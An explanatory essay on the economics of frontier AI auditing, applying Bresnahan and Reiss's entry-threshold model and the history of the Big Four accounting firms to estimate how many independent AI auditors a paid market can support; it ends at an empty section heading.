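# How many independent AI auditing firms can a paid market support?

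## What a paid AI audit is and why the number of auditors matters

In an AI audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check an AI developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard. It resembles the yearly audit of a company's accounts, but AI auditors check whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whether the company guards the model against theft, and whether staff followed the company's own safety policy before a release. The trade is new, and its most important clients are the frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general AI models. A firm that wants to audit them has to pay for scarce specialists, secure premises and testing tools before it knows how many audits it will sell. How many such firms the fees can support is a question about market size, similar to one economists have studied for dentists in small towns.

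### What an audit examines

The fullest definition comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty authors from testing groups, universities and think tanks. An audit would combine verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether specific claims are true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation means measuring the properties of a system or organisation and comparing them with the company's policies, regulations and good industry practice. The auditor would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft and tampering, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Besides testing the model, the auditor would read decision logs and incident reports and interview staff.

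Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives no real help to somebody trying to grow a dangerous virus, based on tests by its own staff. They probably know the model better than anyone, but they work for a company that wants to release it. A single outside test, in which a group of biologists put their own questions to the model and publish a score, gives useful evidence about one model on one day. An auditor also asks whether the biologists had the version that customers will get, whether their questions covered the hard steps or only textbook knowledge, who in the company saw the result, and whether that person could have stopped the release.

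The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts outside assessments into three kinds: those that confirm a developer's internal work, those that test the same safety claim with other methods, and those that give the developer extra expertise and staff. The third kind is not auditing, since nobody is checking a claim. Confirmation comes closest, though a reviewer who only reads the developer's documents will miss whatever they leave out.

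At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. Among the nearest things to it they counted a review by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, of a risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Developers have since begun to talk about much deeper access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

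The depth of an audit affects how many firms the market can support because deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception. They recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second level, as a near-term goal, for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role the audit team lacks. If that is even roughly right, a competent auditor has a minimum size regardless of how many clients it serves.

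### Who pays

Funding for AI audits today comes from donors and the developers themselves, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Governments also pay for some testing. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Other possible payers are mostly hypothetical so far: insurers who want to price a developer's risks, investors, and businesses that build on a model and want to know what they are buying.

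Non-government demand covers audits that developers, their customers, insurers or investors pay for. It excludes government testing. It also excludes donations, because a foundation that supports an evaluator is not buying an audit for its own use. A levy on developers that a regulator spends on audits is a borderline case, because a public body is buying the audits with private money.

An audit required by law still counts as non-government demand if the developer buys it. Illinois has passed a law requiring each large frontier developer to retain an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Cooley, 2026, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*). The developer picks the firm and pays the bill. A legal duty like this gives auditors more clients and makes it harder for those clients to walk away if the fee is too high. Promises have a similar but weaker effect. Six companies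 have told the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, though the pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Brundage and colleagues argue against relying on governments to do all of this work, mainly because agencies struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep pace with new models. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, lists proposals that range from competing verification organisations to a single independent tester or a government body that approves systems before release. The question of how many auditors can survive arises only where private firms may compete, since choosing a single tester fixes the number at one.

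### A firm with two clients

In an example with round numbers, a hypothetical auditing firm employs fifteen people at $400,000 a year each, counting salary, benefits and office space. It needs all fifteen to audit even one frontier developer, so it has a fixed cost of $6 million a year, however many audits it sells.

The firm has two clients, and each pays $4 million for a yearly audit. Each audit costs the firm about $500,000 in computing time, travel and outside experts, which it would save without the audit. The margin per audit is the fee minus this avoidable cost, or $3.5 million. Two audits bring in a combined margin of $7 million, which leaves $1 million after the $6 million payroll. If one client leaves, the firm runs a loss of $2.5 million a year.

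Before its first audit, the firm also spent $2 million on test software and a secure room that nobody else would buy. This is a sunk cost, which means the firm can't recover the money by closing. A new firm will enter the market only if it expects to earn that money back, which would take at least two years of $1 million surpluses. An established auditor has already spent the money, so it will stay in a market that no new firm would enter.

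Free entry is the assumption that firms keep entering a market as long as they expect to cover their costs. Suppose there are four clients. Two firms can cover their costs by serving two clients each. A third firm would not enter, because splitting the clients three ways would bring each firm about $4.7 million, less than its $6 million payroll.

That calculation assumes that fees stay the same when a rival arrives, but they may fall. If competition pushes the fee down to $3.4 million, two audits bring in $5.8 million and both firms run at a loss. Each firm then needs a third client, so a market with two firms needs six clients, while a market with one firm needed only two. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss found a way to measure the size of this effect, which differs a lot between trades.

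Free entry is a strong assumption for AI audits because it supposes that anyone who sees a profit can hire the fifteen people, which is doubtful at present. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, finds too few people with the right skills to staff the stricter audit regimes that lawmakers are proposing. Such a shortage can keep the number of firms below what the fees would support. Grants can raise the number, since a firm that receives them can stay open on fees too low for a commercial rival to survive.

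### Why the number matters

With a single auditor, a developer that finds the work slow, expensive or careless cannot switch to another. The public is even worse off, because if the auditor fails or a regulator bars it for bad work, every developer goes unaudited at once. A regulator who knows this will hesitate to punish the auditor. Brundage and colleagues add that a broad pool of auditors brings more expertise and a wider range of methods, and gives firms a reason to improve them.

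If more auditors share the same few clients, each auditor has fewer clients and depends more on each one. The imaginary firm above gets half its revenue from each of its two clients, so losing either can turn a small surplus into a large loss. Its staff would understand this when drafting an unfavourable finding, even if the client made no threat. Auditors elsewhere face limits on such dependence. Brundage and colleagues cite benchmarks of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees from any one client.

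Auditors of frontier AI would struggle to meet these benchmarks. If the six companies that made promises to the White House all hired the same auditor and paid equal fees, each would supply nearly 17% of the auditor's revenue, which is above even the looser limit of 15%. If two auditors had three clients each, every client would supply about 33%, more than twice that limit. An auditor needs at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay within it. Brundage and colleagues recognize this problem and mention that AI could have a higher limit or that auditors could also sell other work to other companies. The second option looks better, provided the other work is not consulting for the same developers.

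A developer can withhold access as well as revenue, so even an evaluator funded by donations needs the developer's permission to see the next model. A developer that can choose among several auditors can also pick a lenient one, so having more auditors does not guarantee stricter audits. Brundage and colleagues do not say how many firms would be enough. They think it depends on the number of clients and audits, the breadth and depth of each audit, and the supply of qualified people.

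### Three counts of auditors

In September 2026, Curi described a robust set of groups that already test AI for safety and performance. Four months earlier, NetChoice (2026), a trade association opposing the Illinois bill, had told legislators that no credible set of frontier auditors existed. Both can be right, because Curi was describing AI testers in general and NetChoice was describing only frontier auditors.

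The largest count covers firms that advertise AI audits or similar services. It includes established cybersecurity assessors and contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for its clients. Being in this group is little evidence that a firm can do frontier work. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations look at performance and leave out measures such as how often a model writes insecure software. Yet the White House accord seems to admit any of these firms. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule favouring accredited firms, but the accord does lack these definitions.

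Far fewer firms can audit a frontier developer. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Brundage and colleagues put the whole specialised workforce, including government institutes, at perhaps a few hundred people. Between 21 and 50 of them work at METR, and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. NetChoice, which opposes the law, would put the number of able firms at zero, arguing that no recognised standards, licences or methods exist. This argument is more about credentials than skill, but a firm cannot prove its competence against a standard nobody has written. The number of able firms also depends on the depth of the audit. Brundage and colleagues think that outside organisations could probably cover all frontier developers at the lower levels of assurance, but could not do so soon at the highest.

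The smallest count is of eligible auditors, the firms that a particular developer may hire under conflict-of-interest and registration rules. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This rule is more restrictive in AI than in most industries because many people who understand frontier models used to work for a frontier developer and still own shares in it. Desai also questions the objectivity of a firm that helped design the controls it assesses. Suppose five firms are able to audit frontier developers. If one designed a developer's controls and the founders of two others own shares in that developer, it has two auditors to choose from. A second developer may have four eligible auditors, and a third may have a different four.

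The question is how many firms able to audit a frontier developer to a given depth can keep covering their costs from non-government demand alone, and how many of those firms remain eligible to audit each developer. Bresnahan and Reiss's study of American towns shows how much a market has to grow before it can support one more firm. The markets for auditing company accounts, voting machines, online platforms and medical devices show what happened to the number of auditors when clients were few or the rules for auditors were strict. None of these markets closely matches frontier AI, so they are more useful for ruling out answers than for giving an exact one.

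## Doctors, dentists and tire dealers in 202 American towns

Economists would ideally measure how hard firms compete by comparing their prices with their costs, but small businesses rarely publish either. *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1991) counts firms instead. Suppose towns usually get their first dentist at 700 people and their second at 2,500. If the second dentist had the same costs as the first and earned as much from each patient, 1,400 people would be enough for both. Since it takes 2,500, either patients become less profitable once they can choose between two dentists, or the second practice costs more to run.

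The method is appealing largely because it needs only a count of firms and a measure of market size. *Market Size and Competition* (Grant, Kesternich and colleagues, 2019) lists later uses in industries ranging from breweries and newspapers to driving schools.

### How many customers a firm needs

Take a firm that has a whole town to itself. Let S be the number of customers and d the quantity that an average customer buys in a year. The firm sells each unit at price P. Each unit costs it AVC, the average variable cost, which it would save by not producing. With a fixed cost of F, its yearly profit is (P − AVC) × d × S − F. Setting this to zero gives the smallest market in which one firm can survive:

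S_1 = F / [(P_1 − AVC) × d]

The subscript 1 stands for one firm. The bottom of the fraction is the amount each customer contributes towards the fixed cost. A dentist with fixed costs of $100,000 who earns $50 a year per resident, after paying for materials, needs 2,000 residents. The imaginary auditing firm, with a payroll of $6 million and a margin of $3.5 million per audit, needs 1.7 clients, or two in practice.

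If N firms share the customers equally, each of them serves S/N. The entry threshold S_N is the market size at which all N break even, and the per-firm threshold s_N is that number divided by N. Price, purchases and costs can all change when firms enter, so each gets its own subscript. Writing v_N for the yearly contribution of one customer, (P_N − AVC_N) × d_N, the formula becomes:

s_N = S_N / N = F_N / v_N

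F_N is the fixed cost of the Nth firm to enter. Bresnahan and Reiss let it exceed the first firm's, since a latecomer may be less efficient or face obstacles that the first firm did not. The entry threshold ratio compares two neighbouring numbers of firms:

s_(N+1) / s_N = (F_(N+1) / F_N) × (v_N / v_(N+1))

The first bracket is the rise in fixed costs, and the second is the fall in what each customer contributes. If neither changes, the ratio is one, and the market can support an extra firm once it adds as many customers as each existing firm needs. A ratio of 1.5 means that each firm needs 50% more customers than it did with one fewer firm in the market.

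Bresnahan and Reiss give the example of a market where a monopolist needs 2,000 customers. Under full competition, where the price has fallen to the lowest level at which firms can survive, each firm needs 4,000. Four firms would therefore need 8,000 customers in total if they agreed to keep the monopoly price, and 16,000 if they competed fully. Real markets should fall somewhere in between. If a fourth firm enters when each would have 3,810 customers, the market is nearly competitive, because 3,810 is only about 5% below the 4,000 each firm needs under full competition.

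The example also shows that the ratio measures only how much competition changes as firms enter. The ratio is one at every step for a cartel that takes in new members without lowering its price, and also for a market that was fully competitive from the start. An economist needs other evidence to find out how strong the competition is.

### Three firms need four times the market of one

To predict thresholds without counting firms, one needs a theory of how fast prices fall. In the standard textbook case, which economists call Cournot competition, identical firms each decide how much to produce, taking the output of the others as given, and the price settles where customers buy the total. Grant and colleagues work through this case with a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per unit. The price is a − (b/S) × Q, where a is the price at which nobody buys, b sets how steeply the price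 falls as output rises, and Q is total output. With a cost of c per unit, each firm's profit before fixed costs comes to:

S × (a − c)² / [b × (N+1)²]

N+1 appears squared because entry reduces profit in two ways. The margin on each unit shrinks in proportion to N+1, and so does the quantity that each firm sells. Setting this profit equal to the fixed cost gives the threshold:

S_N = (N+1)² × F × b / (a − c)²

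The thresholds for one, two, three and four firms therefore stand to each other as 4, 9, 16 and 25. Two firms need a market 2.25 times as large as one firm does, and three firms need one four times as large. Turning the formula round shows how many firms a given market can hold, after rounding down to a whole firm:

N + 1 = (a − c) × √(S / (b × F))

So N+1 grows only in proportion to the square root of the ratio of demand to fixed cost. Demand has to quadruple before a market that just supports three firms can support seven. Halving the fixed cost has the same effect as doubling demand, and either change would make room for only one more firm in that three-firm market.

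The square root depends on the type of competition. If firms hold the price steady, the number of firms grows in proportion to demand. At the other extreme, rivals with identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. *Static Entry Models* (Collard-Wexler, 2007) explains that a second firm could then never recover its fixed cost, so the market has room for only one firm however large it grows. A market six times the size that one firm needs would hold six firms at a steady price, three under Cournot competition and one if firms undercut each other. A market with a single firm is therefore weak evidence that firms there would not compete on price, because the prospect of a price war may have kept a second firm away.

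### Counting firms in the phone book

Bresnahan and Reiss needed many markets that differed in size but were otherwise alike and had clear borders. They chose 202 small towns, typically county seats in the western United States. Each was at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people and more than 100 miles from the nearest city of 100,000. The average town had about 3,700 residents.

They looked at sixteen trades and kept five: doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers. A trade had to sell something narrow enough that they could find every seller, which ruled out grocers and clothes shops. There also had to be at least ten towns with no firms in the trade, at least ten with one firm, and so on up to five or more.

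The two economists counted firms using telephone books and trade lists, and visited some of the towns to check the counts. They treated doctors or dentists with the same phone number as one firm. *Do Entry Conditions Vary across Markets?* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1987), their first study of the 202 towns, reports that twelve physicians at one clinic in Elko, Nevada, counted as a single firm under this rule. In the 1991 study, counting each doctor and dentist separately changed the ratios only slightly.

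Of the 202 towns, 32 had no dentist, 67 had one, 39 had two and 64 had three or more. Larger towns had more dentists, but population alone predicted the number imperfectly. Bresnahan and Reiss therefore fitted an ordered probit, a statistical model for outcomes that come in steps. They assumed that a town with two dentists could profitably support two but not three. In the model, profitability depends on market size, town features such as income and the share of elderly people, and a random term for everything not in the data. Market size was the town's population, adjusted for people living nearby, growth or decline in the 1970s, and residents who commuted out of the county. They chose the parameter values that made the observed counts most likely.

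### The second firm needs far more than the first

A town needs about 500 people for its first tire dealer or druggist, and between 700 and 900 for its first doctor or dentist. It needs more for its first plumber, about 1,500 by the 1987 estimate.

The table gives the per-firm threshold ratio for each new entrant, using versions of the model that leave out variables with little explanatory power. Leaving them out made little difference to the ratios.

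| Trade | Second firm | Third firm | Fourth firm | Fifth firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Dentists | 1.76 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Druggists | 2.08 | 1.58 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Plumbers | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Tire dealers | 1.85 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The first tire dealer needs a town of 500 people. These ratios imply that two dealers need a town of about 1,850, three need 3,550, four need 4,900 and five need 6,300. The second dealer needs 1,350 more people and the third another 1,700. After that, each new dealer needs about 1,400 more, so the number of dealers grows almost in line with the town's population.

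Bresnahan and Reiss concluded that nearly all of the change in competition occurs when the second and third firms enter. They had expected the ratios to fall more gradually. In *Entry*, a lecture for economics students at MIT, Ellison reads the results as showing that, in every trade except plumbing, profit per customer drops by 40–50% when a second firm enters.

Plumbers have ratios close to one throughout, as if a second plumber didn't change competition. That could mean that plumbers compete hard from the start or that they hardly compete at all. Bresnahan and Reiss wondered whether plumbers can spread their fixed costs over part-time work in other trades, but that should have made the ratio high, and plumbers have the lowest ratio of the five occupations. Plumbers may also have been miscounted. Ellison asks, for example, how to count a minister who does some plumbing on the side.

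Car dealers were an exception of the opposite kind. They were not among the five trades, but Bresnahan and Reiss could include them by grouping all towns with four or more firms. The fourth dealer needed a much larger increase in population than the levelling-off would suggest. It was usually the second in town to sell General Motors cars, and so the first to compete with another dealer in the same make. An entrant's effect evidently depends on how similar it is to the existing firms, as well as on how many there are.

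### What tires cost

To check whether the thresholds reflected competition, Bresnahan and Reiss had an interviewer phone 165 tire dealers in the winter of 1990 and ask the price of a common size of radial tire. The average quote was $54.90 in towns with one dealer, $55.70 with two, $54.40 with three, $51.60 with four and $52.00 with five. In and around San Jose, a large urban market, it was $45.60.

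After adjusting for brand, tread life and local wages, they found that tire prices were about 8% lower in towns with five dealers than in towns with one. Prices in cities were about 20% lower than in five-dealer towns. So competition could still increase after the threshold ratios levelled off at the third firm. Small-town prices had reached a plateau well above city prices, which the ratios alone could not have shown.

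The price survey matches the thresholds less well at the second dealer. The largest change in the threshold for tire dealers comes there, with a ratio of 1.85, but the survey found no statistically significant difference in prices between one-dealer and two-dealer towns. Prices fell only with the third dealer or later. The survey was small and could have missed a modest difference, but if the second dealer does not lower prices, something else must explain why it needs so many customers.

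### Lower margins or higher costs

The later firm's fixed costs could be the reason. The threshold is fixed cost divided by the contribution of each customer, so it doubles if fixed cost doubles or if the contribution halves. We can't tell which from the number of firms alone. The model can separate the two only because margins matter more in larger towns while fixed costs do not, and in practice the estimates were imprecise.

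When Bresnahan and Reiss assumed that every firm had the same fixed cost, their model fit significantly worse in every trade but plumbing. The second-firm ratio fell from 1.98 to 1.56 for doctors and from 1.85 to 1.32 for tire dealers, though they say the ratios changed little. They prefer competition as the explanation, partly because the professionals in their sample have similar training and equipment.

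Their 1987 study pointed more towards costs. If two dentists offer the same service, each can keep at most half of the monopolist's profit before fixed costs. Bresnahan and Reiss estimated this share at 86% for dentists, and above half in every trade for which they could calculate it. Taken literally, these estimates imply that the second firm's higher fixed costs account for most of the difference between one firm and two. Bresnahan and Reiss treated the result as tentative and suggested that firms might be offering slightly different services.

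A second electrician needed a town about three times as large as the first did, while a second plumber needed one only about twice as large, although the trades seem alike. Another economist, Richard Schmalensee, thought that reputation might explain the difference. In the published discussion of the 1987 paper, he noted that customers want wiring that won't burn the house down later, but can't easily check it once the work is done. A newcomer therefore has to spend years earning trust, which is a sunk cost. An AI audit resembles wiring more than plumbing in this respect, because anything the auditor missed may go unnoticed for a long time.

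### Where the market ends

George Stigler, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on markets and regulation, doubted that the towns were separate markets. An early version of the 1987 paper covered car dealers, and Stigler commented that 34 of the towns had none, asking, "Do these people walk?" If residents buy their cars in other towns, the number of local dealers is a poor guide to competition.

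Bresnahan and Reiss tested this in 1991 by changing how isolated the towns had to be. In 157 towns at least 40 miles from the next town of 1,000 people, the second-firm ratio was 1.93 for doctors and 1.82 for dentists, close to the original results. In a sample that included many less isolated places, the ratios fell to 1.05 and 1.13. This supports their choice of towns for the professions, but it does not settle whether the towns were isolated enough for car dealers, since people buy cars rarely and will travel further for them. It also shows that the ratio can easily mislead when customers can go elsewhere, because a doctor with rivals in the next town faces competition before a second doctor opens nearby.

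### A ratio that rises and then falls

Even with perfect data on separate markets, a higher ratio need not mean that an entrant had a bigger effect on competition. In the Cournot case above, firms have the same costs and behave in the same way however many there are. The per-firm thresholds for one to five firms are in the proportions 4, 4.5, 5.33, 6.25 and 7.2, which gives ratios of 1.125 for the second firm, 1.185 for the third, 1.172 for the fourth and 1.152 for the fifth. The ratio is higher for the third firm than for the second, even though the margin on each unit falls by a third when the second firm enters and by only a quarter when the third does.

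Grant and colleagues explain the hump by the profits of the whole industry. A second firm lowers the margin but raises total sales by a third, which makes up for much of the loss. A third firm raises total sales by only an eighth. Industry profits before fixed costs therefore fall by 11% when the second firm enters and by a further 16% when the third does. The hump does not depend on the values of a, b, c or F. It also appears with some other demand curves, but not when customers respond only weakly to price. Grant and colleagues advise economists to compare ratios only from the third firm onwards.

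This weakens comparisons between the second and third firms in the table, but it does not account for the main result. Doctors, dentists, druggists and tire dealers all have second-firm ratios between 1.76 and 2.08, far above the 1.125 of the Cournot case. Either margins in these trades fall faster than in the Cournot case, or later entrants have higher costs.

Differences between firms can also distort the ratio. Schaumans and Verboven (2011), in *Entry and Competition in Differentiated Products Markets*, note that a new firm with a different service may attract new customers as well as take some from its rivals. That makes entry easier and hides some of the fall in margins. They correct for this with firms' revenue data.

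### Hospitals, banks and bonds

Sales data can also help separate the causes of a high ratio. Abraham, Gaynor and Vogt (2003), in *Entry and Competition in Local Hospital Markets*, applied the method to 613 isolated places in the United States and added data on the number of patients admitted to hospitals. They estimated that one hospital needs about 17,000 people, two need about 30,000 each and three need about 35,000 each. The ratios are 1.76 for the second hospital, 1.17 for the third and 0.93 for the group with four or more.

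With the second hospital, the margin per admission fell by about half and fixed costs rose by 14%. Admissions per person rose by 27%, which suggests that patients gained from lower prices or better care. Margins and admissions showed no change with the third hospital, so its ratio of 1.17 comes entirely from higher fixed costs. Only eight places had three hospitals, so that ratio could easily be one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the split between margins and fixed costs depends on assumptions about the form of the equations.

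Their 1.76 is a per-firm ratio, and the matching Cournot figure is 1.125, so a second hospital raised the per-firm threshold by much more than Cournot competition with equal costs would. They instead compared 1.76 with 2.25, the Cournot ratio of total thresholds (9 to 4), which makes competition between hospitals look mild. Grant and colleagues noticed the same mistake in a table in the 1991 paper.

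Competition sometimes keeps increasing after the third firm. Cetorelli (2002), in *Entry and competition in highly concentrated banking markets*, studied banks in 2,257 rural American counties and found ratios of 1.78 for the third bank, 1.45 for the fourth, 1.22 for the fifth and 1.16 for the sixth. Each bank in a six-bank county needed nearly four times as many people as each bank in a two-bank county. In the 1987 discussion, Stigler cited Reuben Kessel's study of financial firms that bid to sell bonds for state and local governments. Compared with full competition, the firms charged an extra $5.09 per bond when there was one bidder, $2.50 with two, $2.33 with three and $0.72 with six. The second bidder had the largest effect, but prices kept falling after the third. AI developers hiring an auditor are also more like governments inviting bids for large contracts than like dental patients.

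### Six companies in place of a town

Bresnahan and Reiss estimated entry thresholds by comparing 202 markets. Nobody can do this for frontier AI audits because there is only one market for them. The formula s_N = F_N / v_N still holds, but any estimate of how v_N changes when a second auditor enters has to come from another trade or from theory.

Each customer in a town is a tiny part of demand, so a dentist in a town of 3,000 would barely notice gaining or losing one patient. If the six companies that made pledges to the White House are the whole market for AI audits, each is one of only six buyers and can bargain over the fee. An auditor also wins or loses a whole client at a time, perhaps through a tender, so thresholds move in large steps. The six companies also differ, since auditing a company with many frontier models takes more work than auditing a company with one. Unlike a dental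 patient, a large buyer might even pay an auditor more than necessary to keep a second choice available.

The market for AI audits also lacks clear borders. An auditor can spread its fixed costs over work for banks or software companies, much as a dentist near a larger town can draw patients from outside. This other work may keep more firms in business than six clients could support.

Entry was also easier for dentists. The 1987 study counted about 148,000 dentists in the United States, so a growing town had many to draw on. Frontier AI has perhaps a few hundred specialists, and two new auditing firms competing to hire them will raise salaries, and therefore F, for every firm. Firms may also choose to compete on quality, which raises their fixed costs, but the formula treats F as given.

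Bresnahan and Reiss observed each town at one point in time and assumed that its number of firms had settled. Pakes (2007) notes that studies of this kind leave out sunk costs, which keep firms in markets that no newcomer would enter. Collard-Wexler shows that the number of firms stays the same when profit is between the level that draws firms in and the lower level that drives them out. The number then depends on the past as well as on present demand. In a growing market, a firm may also enter at a loss if it expects many more clients later. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so the number of auditors before then may exceed what current fees can support.

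Dental patients want good dental work, so a lower price for the same treatment benefits them. But a developer may prefer an audit that finds little. If auditors respond by running fewer tests with smaller teams, F and AVC both fall, which lowers the entry threshold. The market could then support more auditors because each would be doing less work.

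## Why four firms audit most large companies

Auditors can also spend more than they have to, which reduces the number a market can support. In 1988, eight accounting firms were able to audit the largest American companies. By 2003 only four were, although the companies had grown and spread across the world. The number of auditors did not rise as their clients grew, unlike the number of dentists, which rises with the size of a town.

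### From eight firms to four

The fullest history of the decline in the number of large audit firms is *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study Congress ordered from its investigative office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Two mergers in 1989 created Ernst & Young and Deloitte & Touche and reduced the eight largest firms to six. Price Waterhouse merged with Coopers & Lybrand in 1998, which left five. Ernst & Young and KPMG proposed a merger in 1997 but withdrew the plan after American and European competition authorities began to study it.

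The next firm to close was Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts and went bankrupt in 2001. In 2002 prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice. So many partners, staff and clients left that the firm dissolved the same year. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005.

More than a thousand companies needed a new auditor at almost the same time, which gave smaller firms a good opportunity to win clients. GAO followed 1,085 of these companies and found that 87% went to one of the four remaining large firms. Only one of those with assets above $5 billion chose a smaller firm. The companies audited by the four largest firms accounted for 63% of American public companies' sales in 1988 and 99% in 2002. Grant Thornton, the fifth-largest firm, had $400 million in American revenue, an eighth as much as KPMG, the smallest of the four.

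### Most of the fees, fewer of the clients

The four firms are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four. The most detailed recent figures come from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, in its *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025). In 2024 the Big Four audited 87% of the FTSE 350, the largest companies listed in London, and earned 98% of the £1.37 billion that these companies paid for audits. That is roughly £4.4 million per client for the Big Four and £600,000 per client for other firms. All 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor that year moved from one Big Four firm to another.

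In the United States, the Big Four audit 89.5% of "large accelerated filers", broadly companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares, according to Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits*. They audit only 49.7% of all companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission. US public companies paid $11 billion in audit fees in 2010, according to *Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2013).

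Small companies have dozens of auditors to choose from, while large ones have only a handful. Firms outside the Big Four carried out 40% of audits of British "public interest entities" (listed companies, banks and insurers) in 2024, up from 22% in 2020, though they earned only 9% of the fees. Some of this growth comes from the Big Four's own decisions. *Big Four’s AIM exodus accelerates as mid-tier firms seize mandates* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) describes their intentional retreat from London's junior stock market, where mid-sized firms have taken on the clients. Any explanation of why four firms audit most large companies therefore also has to account for the wider choice available to small ones.

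### Fixed costs that firms choose

The economist John Sutton published an explanation in 1991 that works even without mergers. He distinguished fixed costs that technology sets from fixed costs that firms choose. A dentist needs a chair and a drill whatever the dentist across the street does. But an accounting firm can spend more than it must on training, software and industry specialists, hoping to win clients with a better audit or one that investors trust more. Sutton called these chosen costs endogenous, meaning that competition determines how large they are.

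A larger market has room for more firms when technology sets the fixed cost. But if firms choose how much to spend on fixed costs, a larger market also makes each client worth more effort to win, so every firm spends more. The extra revenue may then pay for bigger firms instead of more firms.

A simple version of the model shows how far this can go. Clients together spend a fixed sum R on audits each year and buy wherever they get the most quality for their money. Each of N firms chooses a quality u, which costs it F(u) = u^g a year, so that 1% more quality costs about g% more. The firms then compete in quantities, as in the Cournot case. The avoidable cost of an audit is the same for all of them. If one firm's quality is r times that of its rivals, its share of the revenue is:

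1 − (N−1) / [1 + (N−1) × r]

Its profit before fixed costs is R times the square of this share. When all firms offer the same quality, r is one, so each has a share of 1/N and earns R/N². Free entry drives this profit down to the fixed cost:

R / N² = F(u)

The firms must also have no reason to change their quality. Starting from equal quality, a firm that improves by 1% increases its share by (N−1)²/N percent. Because profit depends on the square of the share, it rises by twice that percentage. The improvement costs g% more. Profit before fixed costs and fixed cost are the same size to begin with, so the firm gains by spending more if the first percentage is larger, and by spending less if it is smaller. Spending settles where the two are equal:

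2(N−1)² / N = g

R has dropped out, so the number of firms does not depend on how much clients spend. The market holds two firms if g is 1, four if g is 4.5, and eight if g is 12.25. If there were eight firms when g was 4.5, each could increase its profit before fixed costs by about 12% by spending 4.5% more on fixed costs. They would keep increasing that spending until some could no longer cover their costs.

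Suppose g is 4.5 and clients spend £16 million a year. Four firms each earn £1 million before fixed costs and spend all of it on quality. If clients spend a hundred times as much, there are still four firms, but each spends £100 million on quality, and audits are about 2.8 times as good. If each firm's fixed cost had stayed at £1 million, the larger market would have supported 40 firms.

When the equation gives a fraction, the market can support only the whole number of firms below it. This is the maximum number of firms that can last, and mergers or a scandal can leave fewer.

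### Does auditing fit the theory?

Sutton's model can produce any number of firms, depending on the value of g, and g is hard to observe in auditing, so the existence of four firms does not confirm the model. Market growth provides a better test. The Big Four audited 1,211 American companies with revenues above $1 billion in 2002 and 1,513 in 2006, according to GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008). Their share was 98% in both years. Sutton's model predicts this, though four years is a short time for a new firm to grow to their size.

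The model can also explain the smaller auditors. Sirois, Marmousez and Simunic (2016) applied it to auditing in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality Revisited*. They argued that the Big Four compete with each other by investing in audit technology, which covers anything that makes audits better or cheaper to produce, while smaller firms do not. Large companies will pay for that technology and small ones mostly won't, so small clients can support a growing number of modest firms. In the United States, the Big Four's share of companies with revenues below $100 million fell from 44% in 2002 to 22% in 2006, which fits this pattern.

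The weak point in this explanation is the evidence that the largest firms do better audits. GAO found no definitive evidence in 2003 that the Big Four did better audits than other firms, partly because outsiders rarely learn how good an audit was until a company gets into trouble. The FRC, however, reports a quality gap between the largest British firms and the rest. Sutton's argument holds as long as clients pay for what they believe is quality, so competing to build a reputation would have the same effect as competing to do better work.

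AI auditors have both sorts of fixed cost. Each needs a minimum team and a secure room, and can choose to spend more on better testing software or extra biologists. If developers pay more for deeper audits, a law that doubles spending on AI audits could turn two auditors into two larger ones. But if developers only want a signed report, auditors have no reason to outspend each other on quality, and the extra money makes room for more firms. Investors and lenders push companies to choose financial auditors with trusted names. AI developers will feel the same pressure only if an insurer, investor or large customer considers who did the audit.

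### Mergers, price, reach and liability

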